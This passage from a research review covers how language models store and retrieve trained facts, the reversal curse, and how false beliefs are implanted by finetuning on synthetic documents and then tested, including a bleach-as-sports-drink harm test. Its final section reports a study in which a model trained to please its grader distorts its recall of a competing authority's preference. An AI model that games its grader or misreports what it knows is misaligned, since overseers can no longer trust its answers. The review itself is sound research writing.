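| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five per person, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, different wording and order | 96.6% |

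When each person's biographies varied in wording and order, the classifiers could identify all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared. Any attribute might come first, so the name was the only cue the model could always use to predict them. Shuffling the attributes once doesn't help, because each person still has only one biography and the model can memorise its order.

Training on the biographies and questions together from the start also worked. The model scored 86.6% on the test half, even with one biography per person in a fixed order. It first learned facts from the questions, then gradually learned to store the biographies in a compatible way.

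These models were tiny by today's standards and were trained only on biographies, but later work on ordinary pretrained models supports the main result. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles. The model answered 16% of questions correctly after training on repeated copies of the originals, and 66% after training on varied rewrites.

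Extraction can also fail when a fact isn't tied to the wrong words. Jang and colleagues trained models on "The capital of X is Y", where the models could rely only on the country's name, and the models still couldn't answer in list form. The researchers trace that failure to the context state, the model's hidden state just before the answer.

### The reversal curse

After training on text that links two names, a model can usually recall the link better from one name than from the other, so it has learned more than that the two go together. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and worded each fact 30 ways without changing that order.

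| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Adding other facts that appeared in both orders to the training data made no difference. Models could easily reverse the sentence when it was in the prompt.

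The next-token loss explains most of this. In "Ilse Tarrow won the 2019 Halvern Prize", the model predicts the prize after seeing the name, but it has to predict the name before seeing the prize. Training therefore raises P(prize | name) and does not directly change P(name | prize). *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-layer model. After training only from name to prize, that model gives every candidate name exactly the same score when given the prize, which matches the result for GPT-3.

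*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal task with a relation R and its proper inverse R⁻¹. A model learns "A R B" and must then produce A from "B R⁻¹". "Ilse Tarrow is an architect" has no inverse that picks out Tarrow, so a model that can't name her when asked for an architect isn't showing the reversal curse.

Berglund and colleagues suspected that the reversal curse affects knowledge from pretraining too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that even trillions of training tokens don't remove the problem, because many facts appear rarely.

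Lampinen and colleagues later replicated the basic result with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Accuracy on the celebrity facts was near zero after fine-tuning, but nearly perfect when the whole training set was in the prompt. However, their model did reverse some facts in the invented hierarchy of animals and objects. They suggest that related facts helped the model do this. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" could connect eagles to birds through the wings.

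Ma and colleagues got better results by adding training sentences that contain no new information. They trained a model with one billion parameters on 100 invented couples. When they trained it only to name each woman's husband, the loss fell to zero, but the model never named a man's wife correctly. When they added statements such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "the name of Bob is Bob", it named Bob's wife correctly about half the time. It first learned a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob, and never entirely stopped using it. The method worked almost perfectly when the names were one-token numbers, but only about 10% of the time when they were three tokens long.

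In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) placed a copy of each sentence with a blank in it before the complete sentence, so that the model sometimes had to fill in the name after seeing the description. This raised reverse accuracy on the celebrity facts from near zero to 45.0% in Google's Gemma 3 4B, but accuracy was 0% when the name was never the blank. Ma and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because "the wife of Alice's husband is" also makes Alice the word to predict.

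Even when the model succeeded, it had probably stored the two directions of a fact as separate entries, although a more complicated connection between them is possible. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the model's activations just before the answer in each direction and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A simple classifier couldn't distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts.

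This makes the order of words in a training set more important than the number of paraphrases. Thirty wordings that all begin with the architect's name won't teach a model to answer "Who won the 2019 Halvern Prize?" A varied collection of documents will probably include some sentences that mention the prize before the name, but these help only if the name hasn't appeared earlier in the same document.

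### A bias towards the topic

A model can lower its loss somewhat without learning any particular fact. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can improve its predictions by assigning higher probability to cake-related words in every context.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that models do something like this. They ran models before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 ordinary web texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they took the average difference in activations:

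δ = mean(h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

They then translated δ into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top results included "Culinary". They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it generated text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the baking model steered this way wrote about a cake baking method.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them trained with SDF on false facts. An AI agent that saw these results and could ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The details were harder to recover, and the agent that saw the results scored 4 out of 5 or higher for only 30% of the models.

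To test whether the bias helps prediction, Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along δ with those of the original model. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. Loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them, which suggests the bias had made prediction worse there. The third model had changed so much in training that almost any such replacement disrupted it. The researchers regard the bias as a form of overfitting to documents that all share a subject.

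Adding unrelated text weakens the bias. With 40,000 synthetic documents, even 4,000 web texts reduced it substantially, and with 80,000 web texts, the model's writing under the influence of δ was about as close to the training documents as its normal writing. Using fewer synthetic documents also weakened the bias. But both changes can make the model accept the false facts less. The smallest Llama model lost nearly all of its bias with the first 4,000 web texts, but its acceptance of the facts fell as well.

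## Why a learned fact may not come out when a question is asked

When a model completes "The capital of X is" correctly but fails on the list entry "- Capital of X:", training may have stored the fact so weakly that only the most familiar wording retrieves it. Or training may have stored it well enough, but the model never learned to retrieve it from a list entry. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the model learns the fact and its wording together. Jang and colleagues separated them by first having a model practise the wordings on other facts.

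### Two stages of training

The researchers invented 2,000 countries, each with a capital, and split them into two sets of 1,000 that shared no names. They used the first set to teach request forms (the wordings used to ask for a fact) and the second to supply the target facts.

In stage one, two copies of a small model trained on the first set. The "statement-only" copy saw each fact only as a sentence, while the "five-form" copy saw it in five forms:

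| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Statement | The capital of X is Y. |
| Key and value | Capital of X: Y. |
| Question | "What is the capital of X?", with Y as the labelled answer |
| Dialogue | The same question from a user, with Y as the assistant's reply |
| Instruction | Name the capital of X: Y. |

Both copies trained on the same amount of text. In stage two, they trained on identical text, which gave the target facts only as statements scattered among sentences from Wikipedia. Each fact appeared about eleven times. Any difference in how the two copies later retrieved the target facts therefore had to come from stage one.

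The main model was Pythia-410M, a research model with 410 million parameters. The researchers ran the experiment with eight random seeds, using each seed for both copies, and averaged the results. They tested 300 of the target facts and counted an answer as correct only if the model's output began with the right capital.

### Results on eight request forms

| Request | Statement-only copy | Five-form copy |
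|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

The two copies did almost equally well on the wording from stage two, but on the list entry one always failed and the other almost never did. Accuracy near 100% can hide differences in how firmly a model holds a fact, so Jang and colleagues also compared the probabilities the copies gave their answers. The penalty on the first token of the correct capital differed by only 0.043 between the copies, which could easily be chance.

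Neither copy was trained on the list entry, but it was not very new to the five-form copy, because it differs from the key-and-value form only by a hyphen at the front. On the two requests that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with any practised form, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", the five-form copy improved only a little, and on one paraphrase it did worse than the other copy. Practice with request forms therefore carried over very well to new facts but rather poorly to new wordings. The result for new facts is the one that matters for the question of storage, because the target facts appeared only as statements.

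None of the eight requests is an ordinary question. The five-form copy had trained on questions in stage one, so a question would not have tested it on an unseen form.

### More training and wrong answers

More training on the facts barely helped the statement-only copy, which suggests that its problem wasn't just that it had learned them too weakly. Extending stage two from 1,200 updates to 4,800 left accuracy on the list entry at 0% with every seed and raised accuracy on "The capital of X:" only from 2.4% to 4.5%. Using a learning rate five times lower didn't help either.

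Earlier practice that taught the model nothing true about capitals did help. One version of stage one paired every country with another country's capital, and another used currencies instead of capitals. Stage two stayed the same.

| Practice in stage one | - Capital of X: | The capital of X: |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Capitals in five forms | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Wrong capitals | 63.9% | 72.4% |
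| Currencies | 90.0% | 98.7% |

The lower scores after practice with wrong capitals may not be due to the wrong answers. That practice used only the key-and-value form, and the currency practice used only that form and statements. The researchers also didn't match the amount of text to that in the five-form practice.

Practice can also happen during stage two. When 5% of the target facts appeared in the five forms, accuracy on the list entry rose to 38.1% for facts that appeared only as statements. With 20%, it rose to 74.4%. When 5% of the facts were instead reworded as different statements, accuracy was 0.3%. Apparently the model needed practice with the right kind of request, which varied statements did not provide.

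### The last words before the answer

Replacing the colon in the list entry with "is" alone raised the statement-only copy from 0% to 94.8%. To see how general this was, Jang and colleagues chose sixteen requests in advance. For each, they counted how many of the final tokens of "The capital of X is" appeared again immediately before the answer, treating the country's name as one token.

| Final tokens in common | Example | Average accuracy |
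|---|---|---|
| 0 | - Capital of X: | 0% |
| 1 | For X, the capital is | 2% |
| 2 | The capital in X is | 42% |
| 3 | The capital city of X is | 59% |
| 4 | So the capital of X is | 97% |

Average accuracy rises from 2% to 42% when the country's name comes directly before "is", as it did in training. But accuracy still varied widely among requests that ended with the same tokens as the training sentence. The model scored 89.1% on "The capital in X is" and 8.5% on "The chief city in X is", so the word "capital" also matters, although it comes earlier. Among requests that kept "capital", accuracy was 72% with two shared final tokens and 92% with three.

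Text further back made little difference. When an unrelated 30-token passage came before the request, the list entry stayed at 0% and the original statement form stayed at 100%.

This is a problem for a model that learns from news articles. The question "Who won the 2019 Halvern Prize?" ends with a question mark, and in a chat, a marker for the start of the reply follows it. An article almost never has either just before the winner's name.

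### Swapping the context state

The final words affect the answer only through what the model computes from them. Pythia-410M processes text in 24 layers. At each layer it has one vector, a list of numbers, for every token, and it predicts the next token from the last token's vector in the top layer. Across the layers, the model mixes information from earlier tokens, such as the country's name, into the vectors of later ones. The context state is the vector of the last token before the answer, and researchers can read or overwrite it at any layer.

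Jang and colleagues tested what this vector does by moving it from one request to another:

1. They gave the statement-only copy "The capital of X is" and recorded the context state as it entered layer 4.
2. They gave the same copy "- Capital of X:" and overwrote its context state at that layer with the recorded one.
3. They let the remaining layers run and read off the answer.

Swapping the vector from the statement form into the list entry raised accuracy on the list entry from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the statement form from 99.7% to 2.3%. Inserting a random vector of the same length did not restore any accuracy, and neither did replacing the vector at the country's name.

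The recorded state might already have contained the capital, so the researchers also tried a state from a request about a different country. The model still gave the right capital for the country in the list entry 95.1% of the time. States from requests for a currency or a population worked nearly as well, at 94.6% and 92.8%. Presumably the later layers still read the country's name from its own position in the request, and the swapped state affects whether they use it to produce an answer.

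Part of this result can be explained simply by the change of final token. Before the first layer, the context state represents only that token, so swapping it there is the same as replacing the colon with "is". Much of that effect remains at layer 4, where a state from "The weather today is", which names no country, restored accuracy to 73.4%. By layer 6, the weather state restored only about 2%, while states from requests that named a country still restored 70% to 78%. The swaps at layer 6 are therefore better evidence that the model computes something about the request beyond its last token.

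### A single direction

Much of the effect comes down to one direction in the space of these vectors. The researchers built it from two requests with the placeholder word "value":

u = h("The value of X is") − h("The value of X:")

Here h is the context state, and u is the average difference over many country names. Scaling u to a suitable length and adding it to the context state of each failing request raised accuracy from 0% to 92.1% on the list entry and from 2.4% to 98.3% on "The capital of X:". A direction built in a model trained on birth years worked almost as well for capitals (91.0%).

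I find this the hardest result to reconcile with weak storage.

The direction is the same for every request and contains no information about any capital, so it can't supply 300 different answers. The capitals must already have been in the weights.

The direction u doesn't fully account for the effect. Adding the full average difference between the two forms' context states restored 94.5%, and removing u from that difference reduced this to 1.0%. But removing random directions that overlapped equally with the difference reduced it to 15.1% on average, so most of the loss didn't depend on choosing u in particular.

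### Shifting the state during learning

The last experiment changed the context state only while the model was learning the target facts. Jang and colleagues started from the statement-only copy after stage one and computed a shift for each of three request forms (list, key and value, and question):

d = mean(h for the request form) − mean(h for statements)

They computed these shifts on stage-one facts, so the shifts contained no information about the target capitals. During stage two, they added one shift or none to the context state just before each capital, choosing at random for each line. They did not change the training text, and they added no shifts at test time.

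| Model and facts | No shift | Random shift | Shift towards request forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |

The scores are for statements ending in a colon, such as "The capital of X:". The researchers didn't use this form to compute the shifts, but all three forms they did use also have a colon just before the answer. Accuracy on the ordinary statement form stayed above 99% in every case.

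A likely explanation is that training strengthens the link between a country's name and its capital for whatever context state is present at the time. Without the shift, the model learns to produce the capital only from states typical of statements, and the shift adds states typical of other requests. Stage one seems to have a similar effect in a different way. In the later layers, the context states for the list entry and the statement stayed similar in the five-form copy but diverged in the statement-only copy.

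The paper's title, *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, slightly overstates how separate the two kinds of learning are. Stage one shows that a model can learn how to retrieve facts before training on them, but the shift experiment shows that the conditions under which a model learns a fact also affect how it can retrieve that fact later.

### How far the result reaches

The difference between the two copies recurred in other small models and in other kinds of fact. These are the scores on the list entry:

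| Setting | Statement-only copy | Five-form copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Pythia-410M, stage two with LoRA | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.0% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.3% | 99.7% |

When Pythia-410M learned five kinds of fact together, the statement-only copy scored below 4% on the list entry for capitals, currencies, populations and founders. It scored 34.4% for birth years, perhaps because years often follow a colon in ordinary text.

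Qwen, the important exception, retrieved most capitals from the list entry without practice in stage one, and swapping in the list entry's context state lowered its accuracy on statements only to 55.0%. Removing the direction u from the full difference hardly mattered, leaving 94.4%. Its pretraining had apparently given it other ways to handle a list entry. All of these models have fewer than two billion parameters. A much larger model also trained on millions of instructions would probably handle the colon in a list entry without difficulty.

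A model that is familiar with questions can still fail in other ways. Gemini 1.5 Pro could certainly answer questions, but it got only 11% right after training on Wikipedia articles. It's unclear how much of this failure has the same cause as Pythia's.

The facts were also very simple, each stated in one short sentence with the country just before the capital. An article gives a model more opportunities to copy and to learn the wrong cues. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from natural text may involve other mechanisms.

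### The case for weak storage

Failure on a reworded question can also be a symptom of weak storage. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, treat a model as a memory of B bits that has to hold M unrelated facts, each with K equally likely answers. Storing one fact perfectly takes log₂ K bits. If the memory has fewer bits per fact than that, some answers must be wrong, and the lowest possible error rate D satisfies

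log₂ K − h(D) − D · log₂(K − 1) = B/M

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). With ten possible answers, a fact takes about 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold about 48 facts perfectly. If 500 facts have to share those 160 bits, at least 65.3% of the answers will be wrong.

To look for this pattern in real models, they trained LoRA adapters on invented names, each paired with a random digit. These are the error rates for a model with 32 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B), where guessing gives 90%:

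| Number of facts | Direct request | Paraphrase | Reworded relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.5% | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| 2,048 | 5.2% | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| 8,192 | 33.4% | 57.1% | 62.6% |
| 28,672 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

As the number of facts grew, answers to reworded requests became unreliable sooner than answers to direct ones. Larger adapters delayed the decline. With 8,192 facts, Qwen3-8B got 70.4% of direct requests wrong with an adapter of rank 4, and 10.5% with one of rank 64. So if a model fails on reworded requests, its developer may well have trained it on too many facts for the adapter.

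The adapters probably had enough room for the facts, even if the formula, taken literally, suggests otherwise. The digits for 28,672 facts amount to about 95,000 bits, and even the smallest adapter has millions of adjustable numbers. The more likely problem is that training couldn't use that room well. Wang, Xu and Guo treat the rank only as a rough stand-in for memory.

Weak storage doesn't explain the results with invented capitals, because the statement-only copy answered direct requests almost perfectly. The list entry stayed at 0% even with four times as much training, and a vector with no information about capitals then restored most of the answers. Weak storage is a much better explanation where direct requests also fail, as with 8,192 facts in the table.

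### Learning the question after the facts

A model can also practise answering questions after it has learned the facts. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B first memorised invented pairs such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] was a meaningless token. It then practised questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" on half of the pairs. After a single pass, the average probability it gave to the right answer when asked the same question about the other half rose from 0.18 to 0.79. The model hadn't seen those pairs again, so it must have stored them already.

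The same study shows that storage limits what practice can achieve. For 100 invented books and their authors, Wu and colleagues varied the number of passes in the first phase and then gave every version the same practice on 50 of the pairs:

| Passes over the pairs | Accuracy with [X] before practice | Accuracy on new wordings after practice | Probability of the right answer on new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
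| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

After three passes, the model had stored the pairs too weakly for practice to help much. Between six and twenty passes, accuracy with [X] stayed at 100%, but the probability of the right answer on new wordings kept rising. More training on the facts may therefore still help after the model recalls them perfectly in the trained wording.

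*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a similar result for a simplified model. Later fine-tuning has to cover enough of the wordings through which the model first learned its facts, though it doesn't have to revisit every fact. If it covers too few of these wordings, the model can fail to produce stored facts in the new format.

### Traces of facts behind wrong answers

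Later training can leave a model unable to answer questions about a fact without erasing the fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts by the end. They examined 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact. Learning the fact had raised the log-probability of a statement of it, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained.

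That figure is suggestive, but a statement can become more probable for other reasons. The model may have learned that "Zorvathine" is a metal, or what this kind of sentence looks like, and lost the part about melting. In a more convincing experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, and varied how they taught each part. The model answered about 8% of questions about the first fact when they taught the ten later facts through repeated statements, and about 46% when they used varied examples, including questions. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. Part of the gap may be because varied examples damage earlier knowledge less, but the experiment shows that training on other facts can determine whether a model can use an old one.

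Questions that combine two facts can fail for a different reason. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained models on biomedical facts, for example that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets it. They then asked the models which drug targets the genes that embryos express. Qwen2.5-3B recalled 99.7% of the single facts but correctly answered only 11.4% of these combined questions.

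The researchers then copied the model's vector for the first entity, here "embryo", from one layer to another while it processed the same question. Accuracy rose to 54.2% with the best choice of layers, compared with 18.4% when they copied a vector from an unrelated fact. They explain the improvement by proposing that training had stored the facts in early or late layers, while the model combines facts in the middle ones. Since they searched for the layers that worked best, 54.2% is an upper limit on what this kind of repair can do. Asking the model to reason step by step raised accuracy to 28.8%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy was 39.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 50.4% with copying.

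In this case the change that helped was at the entity's name, where swapping vectors had not helped with the list entry. "Failed retrieval" therefore covers at least two problems: the model may fail to start a lookup from an unfamiliar request, or it may fail to use the result of one lookup in another.

A model that gets a question wrong can sometimes answer it correctly when given the beginning of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to general-knowledge questions they had got wrong. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers were two or more tokens long. A random first token lowered accuracy.

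A correct first token could also help a model guess the rest of the answer. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that were equally probable and belonged to the same type of answer. The models continued more confidently from the correct tokens, which suggests that they recognised them as correct. But supplying the correct token fixed about two thirds of errors when it had been the model's second to fifth choice, and less than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. This looks more like a range from weak to strong storage than a clean division between stored and missing facts.

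The hint wouldn't have helped the model that named Emily Carter instead of Emily Chen as a company's founder, because that model had already produced "Emily" and got only the surname wrong.

### Telling the two apart after document training

A sensible first step with a model trained on documents is to check whether it can produce the fact in the document's own words. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this for facts from pretraining in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They gave 13 models the opening of a Wikipedia passage, cut off just before a fact, and asked for the missing part. They also asked ordinary questions about the same 2,150 facts. By their measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

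The gap between storage and recall depends partly on how the two were defined. A fact counted as stored if a model passed either of two tests that included the passage. It counted as known only if the model passed all four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse order. The passage may also help a model guess. The comparison is still worth adopting.

Suppose a model has trained on articles about the Halvern Prize but can't answer when asked who won in 2019. A researcher could prompt it with the start of a training sentence, "The jury awarded the 2019 Halvern Prize to the architect", with no earlier mention of the winner. If the model can't continue with "Ilse Tarrow", it probably never stored the fact in a useful form. If it can, the fact is in the weights, but perhaps tied to cues that the question lacks. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models passed this kind of test but still couldn't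 answer questions.

The best way to distinguish weak storage from failed retrieval would be to train the model to answer questions about other facts, taken from a second set of documents, and then ask about the prize without showing it the Halvern articles again. A large improvement would mean that the model had stored the fact but lacked a way to retrieve it. If this practice did little but more training on the Halvern articles helped, weak storage would be the better explanation. If neither helped, the model had probably tied the fact to the wrong cues, as happened with the biographies.

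The test needs a control, because question practice can also make a model better at guessing. A second model should get the same practice without reading the Halvern articles, and only the difference between the two models should count. The invented events of Kirchenbauer and colleagues would suit this test well. They would also need the control, because the models in that study improved almost as much on questions about events left out of training as on questions about events included in it.

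## How recall is tested and why the scores vary

A recall score depends on what a model has learned, but also on the test, which answers the researchers count, and luck. On the invented capitals, changing only the wording of a simple request moved scores from 0% to nearly 100%, and tests can differ by much more than their wording.

### The kinds of test

All the tests below target the invented claim about Ilse Tarrow and the Halvern Prize.

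| Test | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The 2019 Halvern Prize went to the architect | Continue a sentence like those in the documents |
| Multiple choice | Who won the 2019 Halvern Prize: A, B, C or D? | Recognise the name |
| Open question | Who won the 2019 Halvern Prize? | Produce the name |
| Choice between two versions | Two full accounts with different winners. Which is more likely to be true? | Prefer the trained version with both in view |
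| Indirect question | What should the plaque outside Tarrow's library mention? | Use the fact without a request for it |
| Estimate | Roughly how many architects will visit the library next year? | Let the fact change a calculation |
| Debate | Another model argues for several turns that Tarrow didn't win | Keep its answer under pressure |
| Linear probe | No question, only the statement "Ilse Tarrow won the 2019 Halvern Prize" | Represent the statement as it represents other true ones |

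Completion is usually the easiest test after document training, because it looks most like the documents. Multiple choice is also easy, because a model can guess. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A model that scores 40% then knows only 20% of the answers. Real models don't guess blindly, so the correction is rough.

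Failure on an indirect question or an estimate is hard to interpret. For example, a model asked to write a plaque for a building might reasonably describe the timber roof and leave out the prize the building won, even if the model could name the prize when asked.

### Passing some tests and failing others

Slocum and colleagues ran most of these tests on the same models. One model had trained on documents claiming that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, discuss temperature safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last. On such tasks, models trained with SDF mostly used their implanted claims, though less often when the claims were blatantly false.

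The model trained on an inverse-cube law of gravity used that false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it correctly identified the law as false. Asking whether the model "really" believes the law probably isn't useful, because whether it recognised the law as false depended on the request.

The model also often rejected blatant falsehoods when it saw a full account of each version and had to choose between them, but more plausible claims held up much better. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles, lowered acceptance only slightly. More reasoning didn't help consistently either. In tests of Qwen3-32B with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, the model switched versions in at most 10% of cases.

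Most claims also survived four turns of debate against Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, but the difficulty of this test depends on the opponent's arguments. One model had learned that Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when in fact they rejected it. In a published transcript, the opponent argues at length that a 52–48 margin is too narrow for such immediate legal effects but never mentions that the amendment failed.

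Evidence in the prompt reduced acceptance of the implanted claims more than argument did. Acceptance fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account, but the untrained model moved about as far towards the false account when the search result supported it. This test may therefore measure how much search results influence models more than how firmly models hold a claim.

### Belief and pretence

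A model can also pass many of these tests by pretending that a claim is true. In an independent replication of the SDF tests, a researcher told a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that a false claim about honey spoiling was true. This model scored 100% on all four main tests, higher than the model trained on the documents.

Slocum and colleagues tried the same thing and found tests that better distinguish a pretending model from a trained one. Their pretending model did well on open questions and two-option questions, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then wrote scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm. In these scenarios, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the trained one for subtle falsehoods and false versions of past events.

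The replication also included a harm test. The researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B for three passes on 10,000 documents that presented bleach as a good sports drink, then posed as users who were about to drink it undiluted. But the trained model scored very low even on ordinary open questions about the claim. It had apparently not learned the claim well, so the researcher could learn little from the harm test about whether the model would act on the claim.

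A commenter guessed that the documents were the problem because some may have failed to mention the claim or even contradicted it. This is plausible when a language model has to write in praise of drinking bleach. The commenter suggested filtering the documents, or choosing a claim that is harmless until combined with something else. For example, a model could be taught that uranium is lighter than air, then asked whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

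### What linear probes add

Linear probes avoid some of these problems because the model doesn't have to answer questions. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on true and false statements about unrelated topics, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. They then applied it to each implanted claim and its true counterpart, and the claim passed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

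Most claims passed, apart from the most blatant ones. But claims also passed in models that had received them only in a prompt, and those models often abandoned them under pressure. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model will stick to a claim.

A stricter test looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 other facts in the test that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all of those about recent events and three of the five about earlier events.

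The model may still believe a claim that the probes flag. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe seems to have relied partly on whether something was normal or unusual.

Probes can also show whether training on one claim affects others. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports how training Llama 3 8B on false claims changed the average probability of truth that a probe assigned to statements. After training on the false baking instructions, this average rose by 0.38 for the target claim and fell by 0.02 for related statements. After training on documents claiming that arithmetic varies from place to place, it rose by 0.54 for the target claim and by 0.16 for related statements. Each set had only 20 statements.

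The post also argues that training on falsehoods weakens a model's general distinction between true and false statements. Before training, the probe's average for plainly true statements was 0.88 higher than for plainly false ones. Training on false claims reduced this gap to between 0.67 and 0.78, whereas training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left it almost unchanged. But training on mathematics problems also reduced it, to 0.75, so falsehood may not be the cause.

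### Refusals and ambiguous answers

Every open-ended test needs a rule for responses that don't answer the question. Slocum and colleagues excluded refusals from their scores, although the untrained model refused about 50% of the time when asked about recent events, and the trained model about 20%.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that 60% of the answers fit the false version both before and after training:

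| Model | Refusals per 100 questions | Answers fitting the false version | Share of answers | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30% |
| Trained | 20 | 48 | 60% | 48% |

Training didn't change the acceptance rate among the questions the model answered, but it raised the rate among all questions by 18 percentage points. Neither measure is obviously right, because we can't tell from a refusal what the model would have said. If it had answered every question, the untrained model could have scored anywhere from 30% to 80%, and the trained one from 48% to 68%. Reporting the refusal rate next to the score lets readers work out these limits.

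Scores also depend on how ambiguous answers are graded, and the rules can differ within a single study. For practical tasks, Slocum and colleagues told the grading model to label an answer ambiguous when in doubt, and they excluded ambiguous answers from the score. For indirect questions, they told the grader that an answer consistent with the true version should generally count as true if it didn't mention the false claim. Suppose 30 of 100 answers clearly use the false claim, 10 clearly use the true one and 60 are generic. The share using the false claim is 75% if the generic answers are excluded and 30% if they count as true. A lower score on indirect questions could therefore come partly from stricter grading.

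Scores also depend on what information the grader is given. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), GPT-5 mini compared model answers with reference answers, first without the source document and then with it. About 36% of the pairs it had judged nearly equivalent scored below 0.7 when it had the source. In the second round, the grader also had to check whether the answer used the source's key terms, so factual errors it had missed earlier don't account for the whole drop.

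### Low recall of a fact the model has learned

Even a clear wrong answer doesn't always mean that the fact is missing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a model that sometimes recalled a fact and then gave a different answer. The paper studies reward-seeking, the tendency of a model to do what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during training. The method uses SDF to teach a model that two authorities want opposite things, and then checks which one it follows.

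The researchers first trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a particular authority. They then trained the copy meant to please OpenAI's leadership on documents saying that European Union law prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while the leadership prefers explicit loops. That copy recalled the leadership's preference essentially every time, but the EU's only 27% of the time.

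An appendix to the paper argues that the model had learned both preferences, and that its tendency to please the leadership distorted its answers. The first piece of evidence is a breakdown of 312 answers about EU law from a repeat of the test:

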